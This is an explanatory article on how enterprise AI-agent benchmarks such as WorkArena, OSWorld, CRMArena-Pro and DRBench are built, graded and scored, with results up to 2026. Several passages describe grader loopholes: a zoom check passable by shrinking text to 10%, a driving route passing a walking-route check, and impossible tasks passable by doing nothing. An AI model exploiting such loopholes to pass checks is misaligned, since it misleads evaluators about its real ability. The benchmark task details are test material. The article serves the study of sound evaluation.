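# Enterprise benchmarks for AI agents: what CRMArena-Pro, OSWorld, WorkArena and DRBench measure and what they leave out

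## How a benchmark turns an agent's work into a score

Enterprise benchmarks for AI agents test whether an AI system can do office work, such as filling in forms in business software, editing files, answering questions from company records or writing a report from internal documents. Each benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of grading them, so researchers can compare different systems on the same work. Four examples are WorkArena and OSWorld, both from 2024, and CRMArena-Pro and DRBench, both from 2025. All four produce percentages, but these are hard to compare across benchmarks because one may be the share of database records that are correct and another the share of expected facts that appear in a report.

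An agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that acts in steps. It reads what is on a screen or what a program has returned, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it declares the task finished. The software and data it works with during the test are called the environment. A model cannot click on anything by itself, so a program called the harness connects it to the environment. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, keeps a record of its steps and stops the run after a set number of them. It also determines the interface, which is how the agent uses the software: by screen and mouse, through a fixed set of tools, or by writing code in a terminal.

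*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reproduces one harness's instructions for an agent in ServiceNow, a platform large firms use for IT support and staff requests. The instructions say that the model has a browser and is already logged in, that it can navigate, click, fill in fields, take screenshots and run JavaScript, and that it should look at the page again after acting to verify the result. Removing that last instruction would slightly change what is being tested, even if the model stayed the same. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, accordingly treats an evaluation as a test of the harness and the model together.

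A benchmark's users can also choose their own harness. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes runs in which the agent could type shell commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. These runs used the tasks and grading procedure of OSWorld's successor, whose main official runs typically allow only the mouse and keyboard. When two models are run in different harnesses, a difference between their scores may be due to the models or the harnesses.

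### One run, from instruction to score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because it uses an ordinary desktop computer. Each task starts from a configuration file. A program reads the file, creates a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), copies in the task's files and opens the right windows, so the agent often begins in the middle of somebody's work. The agent then receives an instruction in plain English and its first observation, which is a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both.

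The agent replies with a short piece of Python code, for example a click at the point (300, 540). The environment executes the code and returns a new observation, and the process repeats. In the original experiments, the model received only the three most recent observations and actions and had at most 15 steps. A run ends when the agent reaches the step limit, outputs DONE, or outputs FAIL to mark the task as impossible. FAIL is the correct answer for 30 of the 369 tasks, which ask for things the software cannot do.

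Grading begins only after that, and the system first saves or reopens files where necessary. One function then retrieves the item to check, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Another compares it with what the task required and returns a score from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average across all tasks. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for their tasks, which took about two hours of work per task.

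A language model may act differently each time it attempts a task, so one run is only a sample. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the first is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and the second is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right and a 42% chance of getting all three right. The second figure is more relevant for an agent that deals with customers.

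### One business request in four forms

Suppose a manager asks whether her company should renew its contract with a packaging supplier. Each of the four benchmarks would have to turn this request into something a program can grade.

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) generates its instructions from templates that state everything the agent needs to know. An instruction might ask for a contract record with a given supplier, value, start date and end date, so the agent doesn't have to choose any of these. It has to find the form in ServiceNow, open the tab that contains some of the fields, use the date picker and submit the form. A program then queries the database for the new record and compares its values with those in the instruction.

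The OSWorld version of the task would cover one step toward a decision. The agent starts with a spreadsheet of deliveries open in LibreOffice, a free office suite, and must add a column with each supplier's share of late deliveries and save the file. A script then reads the saved file to score the work.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers and sales, so the request here comes from the supplier's side of the negotiation. The supplier's sales team has drafted a renewal quote with a large discount, and the agent must determine whether the quote breaks company policy and, if so, which policy article it breaks. The agent searches the records with two query tools, one for structured fields and one for keywords, and the correct reply is the ID of a single article. In a second version of the test, the agent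 talks to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person asking and releases the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing.

Only *DRBench* (2025) gives the agent something like the manager's own question. The agent learns which company it is working for and in what role, and receives an open question, such as how the company should change its packaging contracts to comply with new waste rules. The evidence is spread over a file store, a chat system, email and the public web. A chat message might contain an insight, the benchmark's term for a short factual finding that a good report should include, such as what late deliveries cost in the spring. Another file might contain a distractor, a plausible finding about something else, such as staff turnover in the warehouse. The agent submits a list of findings with citations, and a language model compares them with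 the expected findings.

None of these graders would assess whether renewing the contract is a good idea. DRBench comes closest, but it has no correct decision on file to compare with the agent's. It scores the facts in the report, their citations and the general quality of the writing and analysis.

The table compares the original version of each test, as Drouin and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and *DRBench* describe them.

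| | WorkArena | OSWorld | CRMArena-Pro | DRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | ServiceNow Research, with Mila and Montreal universities | University of Hong Kong, Carnegie Mellon University, Salesforce Research | Salesforce AI Research | ServiceNow Research, with Mila and Canadian universities |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Software | ServiceNow | Ubuntu desktop with Chrome, LibreOffice, Thunderbird, GIMP and others | Salesforce | Nextcloud (files), Mattermost (chat), email, the web |
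| Source of the data | Templates with preset values; help articles by GPT-4 | Forums, tutorials and the builders' own ideas; 84 tasks from older benchmarks | Company records generated by GPT-4o to fit Salesforce's database structure | Company files generated by language models, with human checks; real web pages |
| Interface | Browser | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Two query tools | Tools for each application, or a browser |
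| What the agent hands in | A changed record or page, or a short answer | A changed file, setting or page | A record ID or a short text | A report as a list of cited findings |
| Grading | End-state check; answer key for questions | End-state check | Answer key; model judge for confidentiality questions | Model judge with a list of expected findings |
| Number of tasks | 33 tasks in 19,912 variants | 369, plus 43 for Windows | 19 task types plus confidentiality tests; 4,280 queries | 100, with 1,093 expected findings |

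WorkArena and OSWorld have harder successors. *WorkArena++* (2024) adds 682 tasks on the same platform and builds on the same checking mechanism. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 long workflows that run across desktop programs and 31 websites hosted by the builders.

### Four ways of grading

An end-state check is a program that inspects files, databases or pages after the run. Its advantage is that the result does not depend on what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Typically, when such a check is wrong, it covers less than the instruction did. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a driving route passes if the program looks only at the waypoints. A check can also miss damage elsewhere, such as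 a second contract that the agent overwrote by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that graders also inspect what should not have changed.

A grader with an answer key compares the agent's reply with a stored correct answer. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but when it fails, it tends to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports a grader that marked 96.12 as wrong because the number in the key began with 96.124991. To avoid such errors, Drouin and colleagues store several acceptable versions of an answer, so "85%" passes where the source has "8.5/10". Huang and colleagues use a language model to extract the record ID from a longer reply before comparing it.

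When the answer is a sentence, Huang and colleagues use F1 to measure its word overlap with the answer key. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the agent's words that are in the key and *R* is the share of the key's words that the agent used. Suppose the key is "renewal approved" and the agent writes "renewal not approved". Then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, a high score even though the answer contradicts the key.

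On long tasks, all-or-nothing scoring gives an agent that forgets the last confirmation after an hour of work the same zero as one that never started. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and compares the final state with all of them, whatever order the agent worked in. Binary success is the share of tasks completed in full, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints satisfied, counted by weight. If an agent satisfies 10, 9 and 5 out of ten equal checkpoints on three tasks, its binary success is 33% and its partial score is 80%. Partial scoring typically errs by giving credit for progress that is worth little. In the supplier example, an agent might earn several points for copying the right name and address into a renewal form that nobody could submit.

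Reports and emails have too many acceptable versions for these methods to work, so builders use a model judge, a second language model that grades the text. The judge can recognise a fact stated in different words, but it can also grade the same text differently the next time or disagree with an expert. If the expected finding is that late deliveries cost 40,000 euros in the spring, and the agent leaves out the season, the judge has to decide whether the answer counts. Anthropic advises builders to compare a judge's grades with those of human experts and to let it answer "Unknown". OSWorld 2.0 restricts its judges to yes-or-no checklists and lets them determine 11.53% of the total score. DRBench relies on a judge for all four of its measures.

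### What makes a score valid

Two common terms for judging a test, task validity and outcome validity, come from a checklist by Zhu and colleagues. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. τ-bench, a customer-service test, lacks task validity on some deliberately impossible requests, which an agent can pass by doing nothing because the correct result is an unchanged database. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, lacks outcome validity when a faulty repair passes because the grader's tests miss an unusual case.

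Construct validity concerns the claims people make based on a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence about the broader ability in question. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam designed for students without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result would not predict how a model handles large numbers.

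Careful engineering can fix a faulty task or grader, but it does much less for construct validity, which depends on which tasks the test includes. A form-filling test with flawless tasks and checks could still be weak evidence of competence at office work, most of which is not form-filling. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Official guidance is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in the first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released for comment in January 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."

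### The builders' own products

The choice of tasks deserves particular attention because software vendors chose many of them. ServiceNow built WorkArena on its own platform, and Salesforce built CRMArena-Pro on its own. ServiceNow's researchers also led DRBench, and Salesforce's took part in OSWorld, though those two benchmarks run mainly on software made by others.

A software vendor can make a benchmark more realistic than outsiders easily could. WorkArena runs on real cloud copies of ServiceNow, which the company provides free through its developer programme, so the agent has to deal with the same hidden tabs and awkward menus as an employee. CRMArena-Pro fills a real Salesforce system with invented records of 25 linked types, following the structure of Salesforce's commercial products.

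The same arrangement may narrow the tasks. WorkArena's categories (lists, forms, knowledge bases, catalogues, dashboards and menus) are parts of ServiceNow's interface, so a job that begins in a competitor's product and ends in a phone call does not fit naturally into any of them. A vendor also has a commercial reason to favour work that its platform supports well, which is a reason for caution about the selection, though neither paper contains evidence of deliberate bias. The expert review of CRMArena-Pro does not resolve this concern, because Huang and colleagues recruited only people who use Salesforce several times a day. These experts can judge whether the records look like Salesforce, but they are less able to judge how much office work does. Drouin and colleagues justify their choice of ServiceNow by its reach, citing more than 7,000 customer companies in 2023, including 85% of the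 Fortune 500. Those figures show that the software is common, but not that its users spend their time on the 33 tasks.

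## WorkArena and office tasks inside one business platform

WorkArena's 33 types of task are small, routine operations in ServiceNow, and Drouin and colleagues varied the values in each to produce 19,912 instances. Twelve of the types ask the agent to filter or sort a list, nine to order equipment from a catalogue, and five to create a record through a form with up to 26 fields. In the remaining seven, the agent reads charts, looks up a fact in a help article, navigates a menu or logs in as another user, as support staff do when investigating a problem.

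Each type of task comes with a human-written script and a validator. The script completes the task in a browser, which shows that the task is possible. If it stops working after a ServiceNow update, the builders know which task to repair. The validator returns 0 or 1. It checks forms and catalogue orders by querying the database, but it checks lists by inspecting the open page, because filtering a list changes only the display, not the records. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, which compares three interfaces on tasks adapted from WorkArena, replaces the browser-dependent checks with queries to the live platform.

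### The same work as instructions and as a ticket

*WorkArena++* chains these operations into 341 workflows. To set up a new employee, for example, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop, registers it as company property and assigns it to the new user. Each workflow has two versions, L2 and L3 (the original WorkArena tasks are L1). In L2, the agent receives a message listing the steps. In L3, it receives a ticket, which is how ServiceNow assigns work to employees, and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base of internal help articles.

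In one workflow, the agent has to delete duplicate expenses. The message in the L2 version contains instructions to open the list of expense lines, filter it for descriptions that contain a certain code, and delete the duplicates so that only one line remains. The agent still has to find the right menu, build the filter and spot the duplicates. But the message describes the intended result, and in harder versions it also specifies which line to keep, such as the most expensive one.

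In the L3 form, the message is only "Please complete the following task." The ticket on the screen refers to an article about managing expenses, which contains these rules:

1. Keep the lines that have a link to a piece of work, such as an IT incident, and delete the others.
2. If all of the duplicates have such a link, or none do, keep the oldest.
3. If they have the same date, keep the most expensive.
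4. If they also cost the same, keep any one of them.

Suppose the agent finds two lines for the same printer repair. One is from 3 March and costs $400. The other is from 10 March, costs $250 and is linked to an incident. The agent should delete the older, more expensive line, because the link takes priority over the date and the price. If neither line had a link, it should delete the newer one. An agent that remembered only "keep the oldest" would delete the wrong line whenever only the newer one is linked. After removing the duplicates, the agent has to return to the ticket, mark it as complete and save the change.

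L3 therefore requires the agent to do the same database work, but also to find the policy, remember the ticket's details while reading, and decide which rule applies. The agent does not have to invent a procedure, because the article contains numbered steps and a link to the expense list. This is realistic for a lot of routine administration, but it makes L3 weaker evidence about work without written steps.

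Other workflows involve more reasoning. In one group, the agent must choose the investments with the highest total return within a budget. In 52 of the 341 workflows, the request is impossible, for instance because it mentions a form field that does not exist, and the agent has to report this. Some versions also require the agent to name the missing field.

### The 2024 scores and the human baseline

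The table shows the main 2024 results alongside newer figures from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026). Lù and Reddy ran Gemini 3 Pro themselves and took the GPT-5 scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. All figures are binary success rates.

| | L1: single operations | L2: workflow with steps | L3: workflow from a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
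| GPT-4o, 2024 | 42.7% of 330 instances | 3.0% of 235 instances | 0% of 235 instances |
| People, 2024 | – | 93.9% of 49 instances | 93.9% of 49 instances |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% of 330 instances | 41.6% of a 185-task test split | – |
| GPT-5 | 79.1% of the full L1 set | 69.4% of the full L2 set | – |

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, completed 77.8% of the L1 catalogue orders but none of the L1 tasks that required filtering a list, which users do through an unusual menu in ServiceNow. The agent had at most 15 steps, and Drouin and colleagues note that some tasks may need more, so the limit may have caused a few of the failures.

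GPT-4o's 3.0% on L2 amounts to seven solved instances, all in the category that tests whether an agent can remember details from one page to the next. Many of the agents' mistakes were basic. One agent opened an L3 ticket, mistook the description of the work for a record of finished work, and closed the ticket. Another could not find the cost centre field, which was on a different tab, so it typed the value over a serial number it had just entered correctly.

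The human figures come from 15 unpaid volunteers who met at ServiceNow's Montreal office. They watched a 15-minute video, explored the platform for another 15 minutes and then tried up to seven tasks each. Together they completed 92 of 98 task instances. GPT-4o completed 2.1% of the same L2 instances and none of the L3 instances.

Most of the differences in conditions favoured the human volunteers. They could take as many actions as they liked, while the agents had to stop after 50 steps, which was enough for most tasks but not all. The volunteers also saw whole pages, whereas the agents' harness described each page to the model as text and cut off the end if the prompt was too long (over 40,000 tokens, or word fragments, for GPT-4o), so a button near the bottom could be missing. The volunteers also had an extra panel that showed whether they had solved the task yet, so they could keep going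 if they had missed a step.

The organisers also gave one hint during the session, reminding everyone to save the change after marking a ticket as complete, because several participants had forgotten. This can't explain much of the gap, because the agents failed at earlier steps of the L3 tasks.

The volunteers were not typical users. Eleven of the 15 had worked for ServiceNow and the group was highly educated, though almost half were using the product for the first time. *WorkArena++* also argues that language models have an advantage because they can draw on extensive information about ServiceNow, probably learned from public documentation and support forums.

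The human score of 93.9% is good evidence that educated people can do these tasks after half an hour of training. It shows less exactly how far behind the models were, because the test harness limited their steps and shortened the pages they saw. Still, those restrictions seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

### Scores in 2026

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 complete about 80% of the L1 tasks, nearly twice GPT-4o's share. In Lù and Reddy's runs, Gemini 3 Pro completed every catalogue order and every menu task, so these no longer separate the leading models. List filter tasks remain difficult, with 35% completed.

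Part of that difficulty comes from the harness. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) ran the same models on the same 330 L1 instances with different descriptions of each page. The compact description lists mainly the buttons and fields a user can operate, while the detailed one contains the page's HTML with layout information and is about eight times as long. With the detailed description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.1 from 55.8% to 73.3%. Most of Claude's gain came from tasks that involve filtering lists. A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, apparently because the longer text led it to refer to page elements that did not exist. A 15-point gap between two L1 scores may therefore reflect the page description more than the models.

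The L2 figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are even harder to compare. Lù and Reddy used the 185 tasks that the benchmark's software reserves for testing, while the leaderboard covers the full set, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The tasks have also changed, and Lù and Reddy found that only 147 of their 185 matched the earlier version. To find out which model is better at these workflows, someone would have to run both on the same instances in the same harness.

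On the test split, every model that Lù and Reddy ran failed all 57 dashboard tasks, in which the agent has to read a chart and then act on what it shows. Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the L1 chart tasks, so these failures could point to a problem with the tasks or the harness. If the dashboard tasks were excluded, Gemini 3 Pro's L2 score would be about 60%. An agent that fails all of them can score at most 69.2% on this split. If the full set has a similar mix, GPT-5 must have completed some dashboard tasks, and probably many, to reach 69.4%.

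Stronger models have come out since these runs, so current agents may well do better. Lù and Reddy did not test L3, so it is unclear how much agents have improved at finding the procedure themselves.

### What a completed task shows

Passing one of these tasks is fairly solid evidence that an agent can do that kind of task, but not much more. The software is real, the script shows that the task is possible, and for most record-keeping work the validator checks the records rather than the agent's claims. A score of 100% on catalogue orders is therefore useful to a company that wants to automate them.

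The tasks still differ from an employee's daily work. One change request in *WorkArena++* requires the justification "gigantean stageworthy plowable gager-ship schairerite", because the benchmark fills the request's text fields with random words. The agent is supposed to copy this text, whereas an employee would ask what it meant. *WorkArena++* also acknowledges that all its tasks take place within ServiceNow and that it does not test safety or resistance to malicious behaviour.

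They do expect the results to apply to other business software, since lists, forms and dashboards appear in Salesforce and SAP too. Lù and Reddy found some support for this when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on successful runs from six other websites, including a forum and an online shop. Its L1 score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, although the training included no ServiceNow pages. Its L2 score rose only from 2.2% to 9.7%, so skill at operating a page seems to transfer more easily than the ability to carry out a whole workflow.

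### Hidden rules that trigger further changes

In a real company, a correct entry can set off other changes that nobody requested. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem. It uses a developer version of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which run automatically when certain data change. The agent works through a set of tools instead of a browser. In 50 of the 234 tasks, it must carry out a job that averages 13 steps. In the others, it must identify a broken rule or predict how actions and database changes correspond.

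Suppose a user has three devices, and the agent must assign two more without exceeding the user's security clearance. Both new devices match that clearance, but a hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three devices. When the agent assigns the fourth, the user's clearance drops, which triggers another workflow that removes any device above the new level. The agent sees only a message that its action succeeded. It then assigns the fifth device, which the user no longer has the clearance to hold.

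Gupta and colleagues measured how often agents reached the goal and how often they did so without breaking any rule in their instructions. They also repeated the 50 jobs while giving the agents audit logs of every database change that followed each action, including hidden ones.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached, no rule broken | Goal reached with logs | Goal reached with logs, no rule broken |
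|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

A validator that checked only the goal would have passed Gemini 3 Pro on 19 of the 50 jobs, but the model had broken a rule in 16 of those. The logs helped every model, so missing information was part of the problem, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 35 jobs with them. The logs also doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per job, from $1.79 to $3.60, and many companies restrict access to such logs.

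Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark around hidden effects, so these rates do not estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary work. A new employee who had never heard of the clearance rule could make the same mistake, but would probably learn the rule within a few weeks. The benchmark does not test whether an agent would learn it too.

### Company policy and the final state of the database

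*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), again led by ServiceNow researchers, takes a different approach to WorkArena's limits by simulating a company with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Its 1,150 tasks cover customer service, human resources, IT support, email, calendars, team chat and file storage, and some require several of these at once. Experts wrote the tasks and company policies, and completed each task themselves in nine steps on average.

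In one example, the agent had to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for articles found by automated search. The agent found the right article through such a search but labelled it "resolution". It also failed to send the email, because it never followed the records from case to contact to user to find the customer's address. Hand-written database queries caught both errors. Across the benchmark, such queries check whether the agent produced the requested result, complied with policy and avoided unwanted side effects.

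The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. When Malay and colleagues gave the agents a plan written by an expert, scores rose by 14 to 35 percentage points, while adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference. They conclude that the agents' main weakness is planning. But the plans also identified the policies that mattered, so part of the gain may have come from that reminder. Another 30 tasks are impossible or forbidden, and the best model refused these without side effects only 53.9% of the time.

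In Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent rerun from July, Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. Some of the improvement may come from the new harness and a slightly smaller set of 1,117 tasks. Scores were still much lower in human resources (26%) and IT support (28%), where policies are strict, than in email (58%).

Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks, because an agent has to pass every check on a task to get any credit. If each task had five checks and the failures were independent, it would have completed only 31% of the tasks (0.79^5). With five checks per task, the higher actual figure would mean that the failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

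Checks on the database can also miss parts of a task. In one sample task, the agent has to prepare for an audit by creating a folder with four documents, giving two auditors access until 28 February, marking two incidents as resolved and deleting an old budget report. Artificial Analysis describes five checks, which cover the two incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' permission to view the folder. An agent could therefore pass without setting the expiry date or deleting the old report.

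## OSWorld and short tasks on a real desktop

OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer, usually running the Ubuntu operating system, while WorkArena limits it to one company's product. Xie and colleagues found that online forums and tutorials had few tasks involving several programs, so they devised many of those themselves. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the work, including 400 hours of checking.

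Most of the tasks are short. The research institute Epoch AI cites a count by Abhyankar and colleagues of the fewest clicks, keyboard commands and text entries each task requires, taken from OSWorld-Human, a version of the benchmark annotated with how people solve the tasks. The median is six actions, which is enough to turn an image's background green when the image is already open in an editor. About 12% of the tasks require more than 20 actions, and 5% require more than 50. One of the rare long tasks, marking students' multiple-choice exams and entering the detailed results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

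### People and models in 2024

For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues asked computer science students to do every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks. The median task took 112 seconds, though a significant number took 15 minutes or more.

The best agent, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using a text list of what was on the screen. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, completed 5.26% using only screenshots.

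| Success rate, 2024 | GPT-4, text list | GPT-4V, screenshots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 20.83% | 12.50% | 75.00% |
| LibreOffice | 3.58% | 1.86% | 71.79% |
| Browser, email and media player | 25.64% | 7.58% | 70.51% |
| Code and image editors | 26.53% | 4.08% | 73.47% |
| Several programs | 2.97% | 6.04% | 73.27% |
| All tasks | 12.24% | 5.26% | 72.36% |

People did about equally well in every category, while the agents did worst on the tasks closest to office work. No agent completed more than 9% of the LibreOffice tasks or 8% of the tasks that involved several programs, with any model or input format that Xie and colleagues tried. The agents often clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action, and an unexpected window could disrupt them.

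### The 2025 revision

Xie and colleagues checked the tasks in four rounds before the release, but by July 2025 users had reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains how a team of about ten people spent two months on the repairs.

Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. Several sites had started to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task relied on. Other tasks had been faulty from the start. In one, the set-up program could try to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document before the word processor had finished loading, which left the agent with the wrong starting point.

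The builders had also overlooked some correct solutions. If a task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, a fair check has to accept the result whether or not the empty line between them changes. The builders had also marked a request to customise the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible, although an agent could do it by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab says its July 2025 update mainly repaired the checks and changed instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI says the update changed most of the instructions, and that about 10% have changed again since. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but under either one, scores from before and after the update come from different tests. Some of the apparent progress may also be spurious, because repairing a check that used to reject correct work raises an agent's score.

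The revision also changed who runs the test. Developers had been running OSWorld on their own computers, and XLANG Lab says some modified tasks to get higher scores. The lab now runs submitted agents itself and publishes the results as verified, though trusted institutions can send records of their own runs instead. When the revised version came out, the best system, CoACT-1, completed 60.76% of the tasks, and the best single general-purpose model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.9%.

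### Scores in 2026

The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results maintained by the AI company Yutori, shows how much scores had risen by 7 August. The table lists single models, which work only from screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard, and agent systems, which are programs that coordinate one or more models. Xie and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one model plans the work and another finds the right place on the screen. All entries had a limit of 100 steps.

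| Entry | Type | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Single model | None | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Single model | None | 83.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Single model | None | 80.7% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Single model, specialised in computer use | None | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single model | None | 72.1% |
| Intelligence Indeed Agent | Agent system | Can run code | 90.2% |
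| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent system | Can run code | 83.6% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent system | Can run code | 81.5% |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Agent system | Can run code; ten attempts per task | 72.6% |

Extra help can raise a score as much as a newer model can. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and reached 69.9% with ten attempts to choose from. The 90.2% score for Intelligence Indeed's system therefore does not show that it uses a better model than Claude Fable 5, and the leaderboard does not name the system's model.

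Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Since most tasks require fewer than ten actions, the agent probably spent many of its extra steps looking around and correcting mistakes. GPT-4 had only 15 steps in 2024, so comparing its 12% with Claude Fable 5's 86% exaggerates the improvement in the models. The improvement is still large, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than three times as high as GPT-4 with the same limit, using only screenshots.

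Developers also publish their own results, which R&D World (2026) collected in June. They include 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The developer's figure for Claude Fable 5 is within a point of the official one.

The test no longer separates the top models well. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 both score 83.4%, with one figure from the developer and the other from the official results. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists computer use among the model's largest gains. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 84.3% for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 63.9%.

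Chance also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, and each has only one official run. Holo3 has two, and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A gap of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

Developers have begun to report results on a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, instead of OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5 has a section on OSWorld 2.0 but none on OSWorld-Verified, and OpenAI cited OSWorld 2.0 when it presented GPT-6 Astra.

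Another response is to grade the steps as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has model judges decide whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%. An agent may miss a planned subgoal and still reach the right result by another route, so the lower score doesn't prove that 83.4% was too high. Grading subgoals does give developers more information for fixing an agent, because misplaced clicks and typing errors need different remedies.

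### Epoch AI's review of the tasks

One of Epoch AI's two reviewers tried to find out what the scores measure by inspecting and categorising every task in a version of OSWorld released after July 2025. This version has 361 tasks, because most testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. The other reviewer gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are estimates rather than exact counts.

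About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In one, a user asks for help force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In another, the user wants to install an extension from a file, which a person might do through menus but an agent can do with one command.

In a further 30% of the tasks, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. In one task, it must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above. A person would probably do this in LibreOffice, but a script can change the file directly, and the result passes the check. Even agents without a dedicated tool for running code sometimes work this way. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for spreadsheets and data to put contact details from several documents into a table.

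Together, these two groups make up about 160 tasks. If a new model improved only at writing scripts and solved 36 more of these tasks, its score would rise by ten points even though it used the mouse no better than before. This matters a great deal if a company's software has no files that a script can edit, because the agent then has to work through the screen. It may not matter to an employer who only wants a correct spreadsheet.

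About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. In one, an agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor, and the check looks for elements at exact positions in the page's structure. If TripAdvisor reorganised the page, no agent could pass. If an agent scores two points lower in November than in July, the cause may therefore be changes to the websites.

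Epoch AI also found that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors that make them invalid, a rate it considers typical of AI benchmarks. Some have a wrong answer key. In a task about a table of prices, the stored answer is 24.93, while the reviewers calculated 25.27. Others don't ask the agent to do anything. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted website and asks what to do. A written explanation would be a sensible reply, but the agent has to change the settings to pass.

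Errors in the checks can make scores too low or too high. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The check also requires a time of 12 PM on both days, which the user never mentioned, so an agent that chose 10 AM would fail despite following the instruction. In another task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet is too large on the screen for them to click on the right cell. The zoom level starts at 260%, and the check only tests whether it has fallen, so an agent could pass by reducing it to 10%, which would make the text unreadable.

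Strict checks of this kind are also common elsewhere. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) found that faulty grading or broken tasks caused 15.3% of 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks.

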